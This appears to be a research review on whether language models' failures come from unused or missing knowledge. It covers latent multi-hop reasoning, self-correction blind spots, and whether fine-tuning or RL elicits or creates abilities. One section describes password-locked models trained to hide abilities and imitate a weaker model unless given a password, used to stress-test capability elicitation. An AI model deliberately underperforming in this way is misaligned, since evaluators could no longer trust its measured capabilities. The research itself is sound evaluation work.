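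These failures were partly a product of the experiment. The same kind of model could often answer immediately if it had learned one of the facts in its original training. After learning that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, for example, it could often name the creator of Kevin's favorite language. It also succeeded when the invented facts appeared together in one training document or in the prompt. A test can therefore overestimate a model's ability because of shortcuts or underestimate it because of artificial training.

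Later models do better on facts they learned in ordinary training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written steps), Greenblatt asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. To limit lucky guesses, Greenblatt combined unrelated facts and chose question types for which always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. In some runs, the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler.

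| Model | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

No model did much better than chance with four hops. The Gemini figures are less certain, because users can't turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and marked replies wrong if they showed reasoning, but some reasoning may have stayed hidden.

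Filler that added no facts nearly doubled Gemini's score on three-hop questions, and repeating the question several times helped about as much. A follow-up that restates the question might therefore improve an answer for the same reason, even if the model writes nothing before answering.

Immediate reasoning and written reasoning can also improve independently. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that can make two hops per written step could reason twice as deep in the same number of steps as a model that makes only one. In its tests, two-hop reasoning without written steps barely emerged in models with 8 billion parameters, although every model recalled the individual facts almost perfectly.

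One of Greenblatt's results shows that a single well-known question can overstate a model's success rate. In 2023, Leo Gao asked whether models would soon be able to name, without written steps, the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. With filler, Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80% of the time, but it answered only 36% of similar questions correctly.

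## Can unused knowledge be told apart from missing knowledge?

Researchers have tried to distinguish unused knowledge from missing knowledge by showing a model the same error in two settings. If the model corrects the error in one setting but not in the other, missing knowledge probably didn't cause the failure.

### False claims that a model rejects when asked separately

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, ran an early version of this test on ChatGPT and GPT-4. They asked the models 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, or whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", were often wrong, and then supported the wrong answer with a false claim. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677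 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but when asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, it answered no.

In new conversations, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognized 87%. Zhang and colleagues attribute these false claims to snowballing, in which a model makes further mistakes to stay consistent with a wrong answer it has already given.

These results are now dated, and they don't show that the models knew the answers to the original questions. GPT-4 could know that 13 doesn't divide 9,677 without knowing that 9,677 is prime. The claims were also all false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have seemed to recognize most of them as false. A second run provides better evidence. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, and the models then answered every senator question correctly and got at most 10% of the prime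 numbers wrong.

### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025; later revised and extended) makes a closer comparison by keeping the wording of the error the same in two conditions. In the first, Tsui puts a wrong answer in the model's own turn and leaves out the end-of-turn marker, so the model continues as if it had written the error. In the second, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies. Another model judges whether the final answer is right.

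Let *p*own be the share of errors that a model corrects in its own turn, and *p*user the share that it corrects in the user's message. The blind spot is

*B* = 1 − *p*own ÷ *p*user

A model that corrects 20% of the errors in its own turn and 80% of those in the user's message has a blind spot of 1 − 0.20/0.80, or 75%. The blind spot is zero if the model corrects both at the same rate.

Tsui used three sets of errors. The first has 286 very simple questions with wrong answers, such as "C" for the letter that comes after A. The second has 1,313 grade-school math problems whose solutions contain a mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted on request. The third has 448 harder math problems with wrong solutions that a version of GPT-4 had actually produced.

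Across 14 models without built-in reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The table gives the average share of errors that these models corrected. For the middle column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Set of errors | In the model's turn | In the model's turn, plus "Wait" | In the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
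| Grade-school math | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder math | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Correction rates varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the simple questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B corrected only one of 286.

Tsui also tested two models whose weights aren't public. Claude 3.5 Haiku had blind spots of 16% on the simple questions, 63% on grade-school math and 79% on harder math. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 57%, 33% and 34%. Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the simple errors when they were in the user's message, but only 42.7% when they were in its own turn. The model can hardly have lacked the knowledge that C doesn't follow A. More likely, it stopped because "The answer is C" already looks like a complete reply.

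A model can have a large blind spot even when most of its failures don't come from unused knowledge. If it corrects 2% of errors in its own turn and 8% in the user's message, its blind spot is 75%, yet it fails on 92% of the errors wherever they appear. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern on the harder math problems, where it corrected 2.0% of errors in its own turn and 18.1% in the user's message. Its blind spot was 89%, but it showed no sign in the test of having the knowledge to correct about four in five of the errors.

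### What the word "Wait" adds

Adding "Wait" cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, from 64.5% to about 7%. This is some of the best evidence for the view that a correction reveals an existing capability. "Wait" gives no information about the problem, and switching answers alone can't explain corrections to open-ended math problems, so the models must supply the content of those corrections themselves.

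Tsui tested Qwen3-14B with its thinking mode both on and off. On average across the three sets, the model corrected 11.7% of the errors in its own turn with thinking off and 84.3% with thinking on. With thinking off but "Wait" added, it corrected 86.8%.

Still, "Wait" does more than remove an obstacle. It suggests that the preceding text contains a mistake, and it makes the model keep writing when it might otherwise have stopped. Every item in this benchmark does contain a mistake, so the scores don't measure how often "Wait" would make the model change a right answer to a wrong one. "But" and "However" raised corrections on grade-school math to about 60%, but they also signal a change of direction, so these results don't show how much a neutral word would have helped.

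The simple questions are weaker evidence than the math problems, because about half of them offer only two numbers to choose from.

A user's "Are you sure?" may not work as well as "Wait". Tsui put "Wait" in the model's own turn, as if the model had started to doubt its answer. A chatbot user normally can't do this, and a user's doubt may also lead the model to defer to the user.

### A direction that tracks whose turn it is

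Tsui also looked for the cause of the blind spot inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Tsui found a direction in these activations that separates errors in the user's message from errors in the model's own turn, and called it the conversational-role direction. If the model treats an error differently because of whose turn it is in, moving the activations along this direction should change how often the model corrects the error.

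Tsui shifted the models' activations toward the user-message state while they processed errors in their own turns. At a moderate strength, this raised Llama's corrections on grade-school math from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a shift of the same size in a random direction left them at 1.9%. Tsui derived the direction from the grade-school problems, but it also raised Llama's corrections on the other two sets, from 13.6% to 48.6% on the simple questions and from 2.0% to 13.4% on harder math. The effect on Qwen was smaller. Its corrections rose from 19.0% to 31.4% on grade-school math, and the shift had no clear advantage over a random one on the simple questions.

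This result is hard to explain if the models lacked the knowledge. Tsui applied the same shift to every problem, so the shift can't have contained the answers. But Llama still corrected more of the grade-school errors when they were in the user's message (65.2%). A stronger shift raised Qwen's figure to 60.8% but reduced Llama's gains on the simple questions. At that strength, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as if its own text had come from a user.

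"Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism. Tsui tested only two model families, both at 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may work differently.

The blind spot also shrinks with training. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of written reasoning that included mistakes and corrections. This cut the model's blind spot by an average of 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, yet the model improved on math problems. Tsui concludes that the examples taught a general habit of correcting errors rather than mathematical knowledge.

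The percentage slightly overstates the improvement, because the blind spot also shrinks when the model corrects fewer errors in the user's message. On grade-school math, Llama's correction rate rose from 1.9% to 36.3% for errors in its own turn, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% for errors in the user's message.

### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Tsui takes the effect of "Wait" to suggest that "the capability exists but requires activation". This is reasonable for the planted errors, but most of them are in problems that the models could have solved, especially in the two easier sets. Missing knowledge is therefore rare in the experiment, whereas a model's own errors tend to occur where its knowledge is weak.

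To see how far the result extends, Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and showed each model its own errors in a user's message. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the questions. Qwen2.5-7B corrected only 6.4% of its own math errors, although it had corrected 89.5% of the errors planted in grade-school math when those were in the user's message. Some of its own errors came from olympiad-level problems. Without the hardest problems, it corrected 12.5%, but that figure is based on only 64 errors.

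Tsui describes the range of 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. It is a lower bound because a model may have that knowledge and still fail to use it when the error is in a user's message. The true share could be much higher, at least where answers are easy to check. Stav and colleagues found, for example, that Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected most of its own errors about logical formulas without any hint.

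Even the lower bound is uncertain. The lowest figure for factual questions was 5.3% of 76 errors, with a margin of error of 5.1 points, so the true rate could be close to zero. Showing a model its error again also gives it another try, which may succeed by chance.

These numbers don't settle how many of these errors came from unused knowledge. If the true share is near the lower bound, about nine in ten came from missing knowledge, and eliminating the blind spot would have fixed few of them. If it is far above the bound, most of the errors may have been avoidable. The much larger figure of 64.5% can't settle this because it describes only how models treat errors that someone else inserted.

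A model may also treat planted text differently from its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judged actions most leniently when they had produced those actions themselves. This leniency was often weak or absent for planted text, and stating who had produced an action made little difference.

### Is the user's message itself a cue?

Moving an error from the model's turn to the user's message changes who appears to have made it, but it may also imply a request to check, because someone who sends a question with an answer attached probably wants the answer checked. The model also starts a new reply instead of continuing one that may already look finished. The higher correction rate could therefore come from the implied request, in which case the user's message works much like a follow-up prompt.

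Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested part of this explanation. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's written reasoning. In some conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word under a different label, such as a user message, calculator output or an entry in the model's memory. In every condition, they then told the model to audit its reasoning and correct any wrong intermediate result.

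The experiments covered 12 combinations of model and task, mostly with 30 problems each. In 10 of them, at least one label made the model significantly more likely to name the false claim and reject it, with increases of 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B rejected none of the 30 false claims in math when they appeared only in its own reasoning, but it rejected 26 when they also appeared as memory entries.

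An implied request to check can't fully explain this, because the model received an explicit request every time. Repeating the claim can't fully explain it either. When Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside Qwen2.5-72B's reasoning, the share of claims it rejected rose only from 16.7% to 23.3%, compared with 70.0% when the copy was in a memory entry.

However, the label still acts as a cue. When Chen and colleagues replaced the word "memory" in the tag with the nonsense word "xqzy", Qwen rejected only 30.0% of the claims, about the same as when the claim was in plain brackets (33.3%). Much of the effect thus depends on the meaning of the word "memory", and not just on the claim coming from outside the model's reasoning. In a separate test, instructing Qwen in one sentence to treat the memory as true and not to verify it raised the share of false claims it adopted from 3.3% to 70%.

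Chen and colleagues also checked how often two models reached the right final answer, and this changes what their main result means for corrections. The table gives the percentages.

| Where the claim was repeated | Qwen2.5-72B, rejected the claim | Qwen2.5-72B, right final answer | Llama 3.3 70B, rejected the claim | Llama 3.3 70B, right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 16.7 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
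| User message | 43.3 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Calculator output | 43.3 | 76.7 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Memory entry | 70.0 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 56.7 |

The new labels mainly changed whether the models pointed out the error. None of the changes in final answers was statistically significant, although 30 problems are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Llama reached the right answer 70% of the time without ever naming the false claim, so it must have recalculated without commenting on the mistake.

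That supports the idea that the models already had the relevant knowledge, since they often used it even when the error was only in their own reasoning. It also means that failing to admit a mistake is poor evidence that a model couldn't correct it. Tsui's results are more informative here because Tsui scored final answers.

The two studies appear to disagree about whether "Wait" matters, but they tested it in different places. Chen and colleagues put it in the user's message, before a repeated claim, and call it incidental because adding it beat the claim alone in only two of the 12 combinations. Tsui put it in the model's own turn, where nothing else drew attention to the error. Both results can be right, since the word may matter a great deal when it is the only sign of a problem but very little when the prompt already tells the model to look for errors.

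### Recovery without a follow-up

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models recover from a planted error without a follow-up, a "Wait" or a change of label. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a math problem. Another model then inserted an error, such as changing a multiplication to a division, and the first model continued from there.

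In one problem, a worker named Eliza earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered text gave 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated her overtime rate using 1.5, then noted that the problem gives 1.2 and corrected itself. The table gives the percentage of right answers on grade-school math for five of the seven models.

| Model | No planted error | After a planted error |
|---|---|---|
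| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 |

Silver and colleagues conclude that models may correct themselves more often than the research literature suggests, while Tsui emphasizes how often they fail to. Their measurements are broadly compatible. Llama 3.3 70B recovered from 43.1% of the planted errors in Silver and colleagues' study and 27.5% of those in Tsui's grade-school problems, while Qwen 2.5 72B recovered from 41.8% and 58.0%, respectively. In both studies, these models corrected some errors unprompted and left many others that they could probably have fixed.

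The first column also suggests that missing knowledge can explain few of Llama's failures after a planted error, since Llama solved 96.4% of the problems when nobody interfered. But Silver and colleagues warn that the errors they planted may be unusually easy to spot. In Eliza's case, for example, the altered number contradicts the question. A model's own mistakes may be more plausible.

The studies also agree that models trained to reason at length have less trouble with planted errors. DeepSeek R1 lost only about seven points after a planted error, and Tsui found small or even negative blind spots in such models. In a small check by Chen and colleagues, R1 named and rejected every false claim, whatever its label. Current models that reason before they answer may therefore be much less likely to leave a planted error uncorrected when they have the knowledge to correct it.

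None of these studies used a question like the car wash one, but a researcher could tell Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a friend recommends walking there to get the car washed. If the model rejected that advice but accepted it for the gift card errand, that would show the model could notice that the car has to be there without a leading follow-up. Accepting both would be harder to interpret, because the short distance might mislead the model again, as it did in the original question.

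## Does a little training make the success steady?

When Tsui trained a model on 5,306 examples of corrections, the gains seemed to come from a changed habit rather than new knowledge. Researchers can use training in a similar way to test any model that succeeds only sometimes, or only after a follow-up. If very little training makes its success steady, the model probably had the ability already, but if it needs a great deal, it probably learned the ability from the training.

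### How much is a little?

Success after training on only a few examples doesn't by itself prove that the model already had the capability. A model could learn from two or three examples to answer "drive" whenever someone mentions a car wash, without taking the car into account.

A better test is to compare the result with the effect of the same training on a model known to lack the ability. Suppose ten examples produce steady success in 90% of models that already have an ability and in 10% of models that lack it. Steady success after ten examples then makes the odds that the model already had the ability 9 times as high. If ten examples produce steady success in 90% of both kinds of model, the result is no evidence either way. The comparison model could be a smaller one, or one whose training data left out the subject.

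Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a finer measure than the number of examples. Just before a model trains on each example, they record how unexpected it finds the right answer, in bits. They add up these costs and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *nL*

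Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i*, *n* is the number of examples, and *L* is the average loss on a new example after training. EDL (excess description length) is the amount of generally useful information the model learned from the examples.

Suppose two models train on 1,000 four-option questions, and each model's loss falls from 2 bits per question, the loss from random guessing, to 0.1. The first model stays at 2 bits for five questions and then drops to 0.1, so its EDL is 5 × 1.9, or 9.5 bits. The second improves evenly over all 1,000 questions, so its EDL is about 950 bits. The models perform equally well before and after training, but the second had to take in about a hundred times as much information.

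Donoway and colleagues also explain how a single example can have a large effect. "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?", and one example shows a model which kind of response to give without teaching it to add. Models also pick up the format of an answer quickly, which can look like a sudden gain in ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. EDL also depends on the training method, so comparing it between two models is fair only if both get the same training.

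### Abilities that researchers had hidden

To use the odds calculation, researchers need to know how often a little training works on models that do have the ability. They can't measure this on ordinary models, because nobody knows for certain what those models can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding abilities in models with about 7 billion parameters. The models performed well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then trained the models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance returned.

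| Task | Problems in the data set | Recovery after training on good examples |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Nearly complete, mostly from a few examples |
| Competition math | 12,500 | Nearly complete, mostly from a few examples |
| Explaining what is wrong with a program | 3,726 | Fast, but well short of complete |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Nearly complete, but only after a few hundred examples |

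When the task required a long answer, a single example often restored most of the performance. MMLU probably needed more examples because a one-letter answer gives a model much less information than a whole program does. Three hundred answers to four-option questions contain at most 600 bits. The number of examples is therefore a poor way to compare tasks.

In a model with hidden abilities in both code and math, training on examples of one also helped restore the other, usually even when each had its own password. Code examples don't teach algebra, so improvement on a subject missing from the examples is another sign that training brings out an ability the model already had.

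The quality of the examples mattered too. Locked models trained on examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often much worse than they did with the password. In two of the four tasks, accuracy rose slightly when Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on answers from the weak model it was already imitating. Those answers were no better than its own, so they are unlikely to have taught it anything.

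Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This method needs scores but no examples of good answers. It restored most of the performance in writing code and explaining errors, but worked less well in math, where the model being imitated was so weak that there were few right answers to reward. The ability may therefore still be there when reinforcement learning fails.

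The study shows that a little training rarely fails to bring out an ability hidden in this way. Every locked model had the ability, so the study can't show how often the same training would produce steady success in a model without it. Researchers need both rates to calculate the odds that a model with steady success after training already had the ability.

### Prompts compared with training

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* names prompting and task-specific fine-tuning as the two common ways to draw out an ability. A follow-up is a kind of prompt, so it matters whether prompting and fine-tuning draw out the same abilities.

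Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if it shows that ability under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. Asking the model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not. "Are you sure?" would clearly be reasonable, while Jo's leading question is a borderline case.

The MMLU experiment shows that training can succeed where a prompt fails. Every prompt included a sample question with its correct answer, and the locked model still did badly until it had trained on a few hundred examples. But Greenblatt and colleagues had trained it to do badly even with the sample question, so the result doesn't show how often prompts fail on ordinary models. They also consider their models a poor test of prompting methods, because they made no special effort to make the models resist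 clever prompts.

Easy fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that no reasonable prompt would, and Greenblatt and colleagues don't count these as abilities the model already had. A model that succeeds only after training may therefore have been close to having the ability without having it in their sense. The evidence that a model already had the ability is stronger if it recovers after an uninformative follow-up and then needs only a few examples to become steady than if it does only one of these.

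### Twenty-nine examples

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2025 study, compared how models of different sizes responded to training on the same 29 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1. After training, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct recovered much of the performance expected of a reasoning model. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters made small gains or got worse.

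This pattern suggests that the examples brought out an ability the larger model already had. If they had contained enough to teach reasoning from scratch, the smaller models should have benefited too. The smaller models did get better at predicting the text of similar solutions, so they apparently learned how such solutions read without becoming much better at solving problems.

A calculation from Donoway and colleagues' paper also makes it look unlikely that the training taught the skill. If a skill has *n* separate parts and each random example covers one, a learner needs about *n*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*) examples to see every part, or about 29 for ten parts. A long worked solution can cover several parts, but 29 solutions still seem too few to teach everything that difficult mathematics requires.

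A larger model's greater capacity to store what it learns is unlikely to explain its improvement, because the study's 32-billion-parameter model still improved substantially when retrained with only 0.03% as many adjustable parameters. Larger models might still learn new things from fewer examples. A fairer comparison would use a large model known to lack the ability, but such a model is hard to find.

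*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, also from 2025, restricted training to a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold only 200 bytes, about as much as two lines of text. Most of what the improved models knew must already have been in the other parameters, although learning the right answer format could account for some of the gain.

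### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers adds abilities or only makes existing ones dependable. In this training, a model tries each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes whatever led to right answers more likely. The trained model clearly does better on a single try, but researchers dispute whether it can solve anything the original couldn't have solved with enough tries.

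Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training using pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries. The trained models did better on a single try, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. In another experiment, training raised single-try accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved in 256 tries.

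Yue and colleagues conclude that the training increases the likelihood of solutions the model could already produce, but makes some rarer ones less likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen3-14B, a newer model. Its single-try accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but the share of problems it solved within 64 tries fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Luck could explain part of this pattern. Answers in AIME, a mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved and found valid reasoning for five of the six they could judge. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible.

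Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the most direct reply in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted a try as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the base model it was trained from on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every number of tries up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems and absent on Minerva. A much smaller model judged the reasoning, though it checked each solution several times.

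Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answers can improve the reasoning. If valid reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does, it earns above-average rewards and becomes more common. But the model must already produce some valid reasoning for training to reinforce. The explanation therefore fits at least as well with the view that training makes an existing ability dependable as with the view that it adds a new one.

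### When does a rare success count as an ability?

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (February 2026) argues that making small steps dependable can produce a new ability. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises the rate for each step to 70%, the model solves it 16.8% of the time (0.7⁵).

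The paper tested this idea by training models on single operations in invented algebraic systems and then giving them problems with two to five operations. Before training, a model had failed some of these problems in all 128 tries. After training, models solved 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. The paper counts this as a new capability, though some Llama and Gemma models got worse at single operations they had already mastered.

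A model with no successes in 128 tries could still have a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The imaginary model with a rate of 0.24% would have a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 tries and a 92% chance in 1,024. Researchers would probably call its later success a new ability if they had stopped at 128 tries, but one it had all along if they had continued to 1,024.

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) accept this dependence on the number of tries. They define elicitation as raising the probability of behavior that a model can already produce within a practical budget, and creation as extending what it can reach. They also show how large an effect elicitation can have. Let *p*(*y*) be the original probability of answer *y* and *R*(*y*) its reward, and let β set the penalty for departing from the original model.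 The ideal result of training is

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/β)

If right answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0 and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 22,000. This raises a success rate of 0.1% to 96%, but a rate of exactly zero stays at zero. A large improvement can therefore come entirely from making a rare success common.

Li and Liu think that reinforcement learning can help create abilities when combined with search, tools or feedback on intermediate steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that such training can take a model beyond its original capacity. Training on a stronger model's solutions can also give a model new abilities. In Yue and colleagues' study, a model trained this way beat the original model however many tries each was given. The 29 examples also came from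 a stronger model, so the argument that they taught nothing depends on there being so few of them.

### A comparison with models that lack a method

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, come close to making a comparison with a model known to lack the ability. They fine-tuned three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with 11 relabeled numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. They trained one version on solutions that worked forward through the operations, another on solutions that worked backward from the result, and a third on both. They then trained all three on longer problems with reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of longer problems each version solved on a single try.

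| Methods seen | Find the start, before | Find the start, after | Find the result, before | Find the result, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 10.7 | 11.0 | 97.1 | 99.3 |
| Backward only | 38.9 | 96.0 | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| Both | 27.1 | 94.1 | 64.3 | 97.1 |

The natural way to solve problems that ask for the starting number is to work backward. The model that had seen both the forward and backward methods improved from 27.1% to 94.1% on these problems, while the one that had seen only the forward method stayed near the 9% expected from guessing. Both had the same reinforcement learning, so the comparison shows that the improvement depended on a method the model already had. The model learned to choose the right method for each problem in only about 40 training steps, but took longer to get better at carrying it out. The experiment used a single small model on an artificial task.

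Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning could teach the model to chain problems together, using each answer in the next problem. The model learned to solve chains of three to five if it had already seen chains of two, but it didn't improve on chains at all if it had seen only separate problems, even though it had the individual skills.

Other studies differ on how readily models learn to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on separate math skills improved each one but rarely helped with problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also concludes that training on separate skills may not be enough to teach models to combine them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, however, found large gains on multi-step problems after training on single steps, perhaps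 because its models could already chain steps.

Training on some combinations seems to help with others. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on three-part problems after training on two-part ones, compared with 40.3% after ordinary training. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained models to combine given numbers to reach a target, and found that the models could build solutions with structures they hadn't seen in training.

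The car wash question also requires a model to combine things it knows. If models sometimes need training to do that, a model could know every relevant fact and still lack the ability to answer.

### Why the test can mislead

A deliberately hidden ability may be easier to restore than one that never fully formed. The password-locked models were good at their tasks before they learned when to hide that ability. A model that answers "walk" may never have learned to look for unstated requirements. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that natural failures may depend on context in more complicated ways than a password, and that the underlying abilities may be less prominent in the model.

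They checked part of this concern by training very small models from scratch, with the ability hidden from the start. Restoring the ability took two to four times as many examples as it did in models that had learned the task first and learned to hide it later, though still not many. But these models had also learned to do the task fully when the password was present, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with a half-formed ability. Such an ability might need a lot of training to become reliable, and it would then look as if the training had taught it.

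Training can also teach a model the ability it is meant to test for. After a model has trained on 500 errands, its success is no longer clear evidence of what it could do before. Testing after one, two, four and eight examples would help. If the success rate jumps after the first few examples and then changes little, that suggests training drew out an ability the model already had, while a slow climb suggests training taught it. Learning the format can also cause an early jump, so the test questions should differ from the training examples in everything but the ability being tested.

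None of these studies trained a model on errands like the car wash. A study that did would have to include partners such as the gift card errand in the training examples and measure selectivity on new errands. If eight such examples raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's selectivity on new errands to nearly 1 but did little for a comparison model that had shown no sign of the ability, that would be good evidence that Sonnet had failed because it wasn't using an ability it had. If both models improved equally, they could have learned the rule from the examples.
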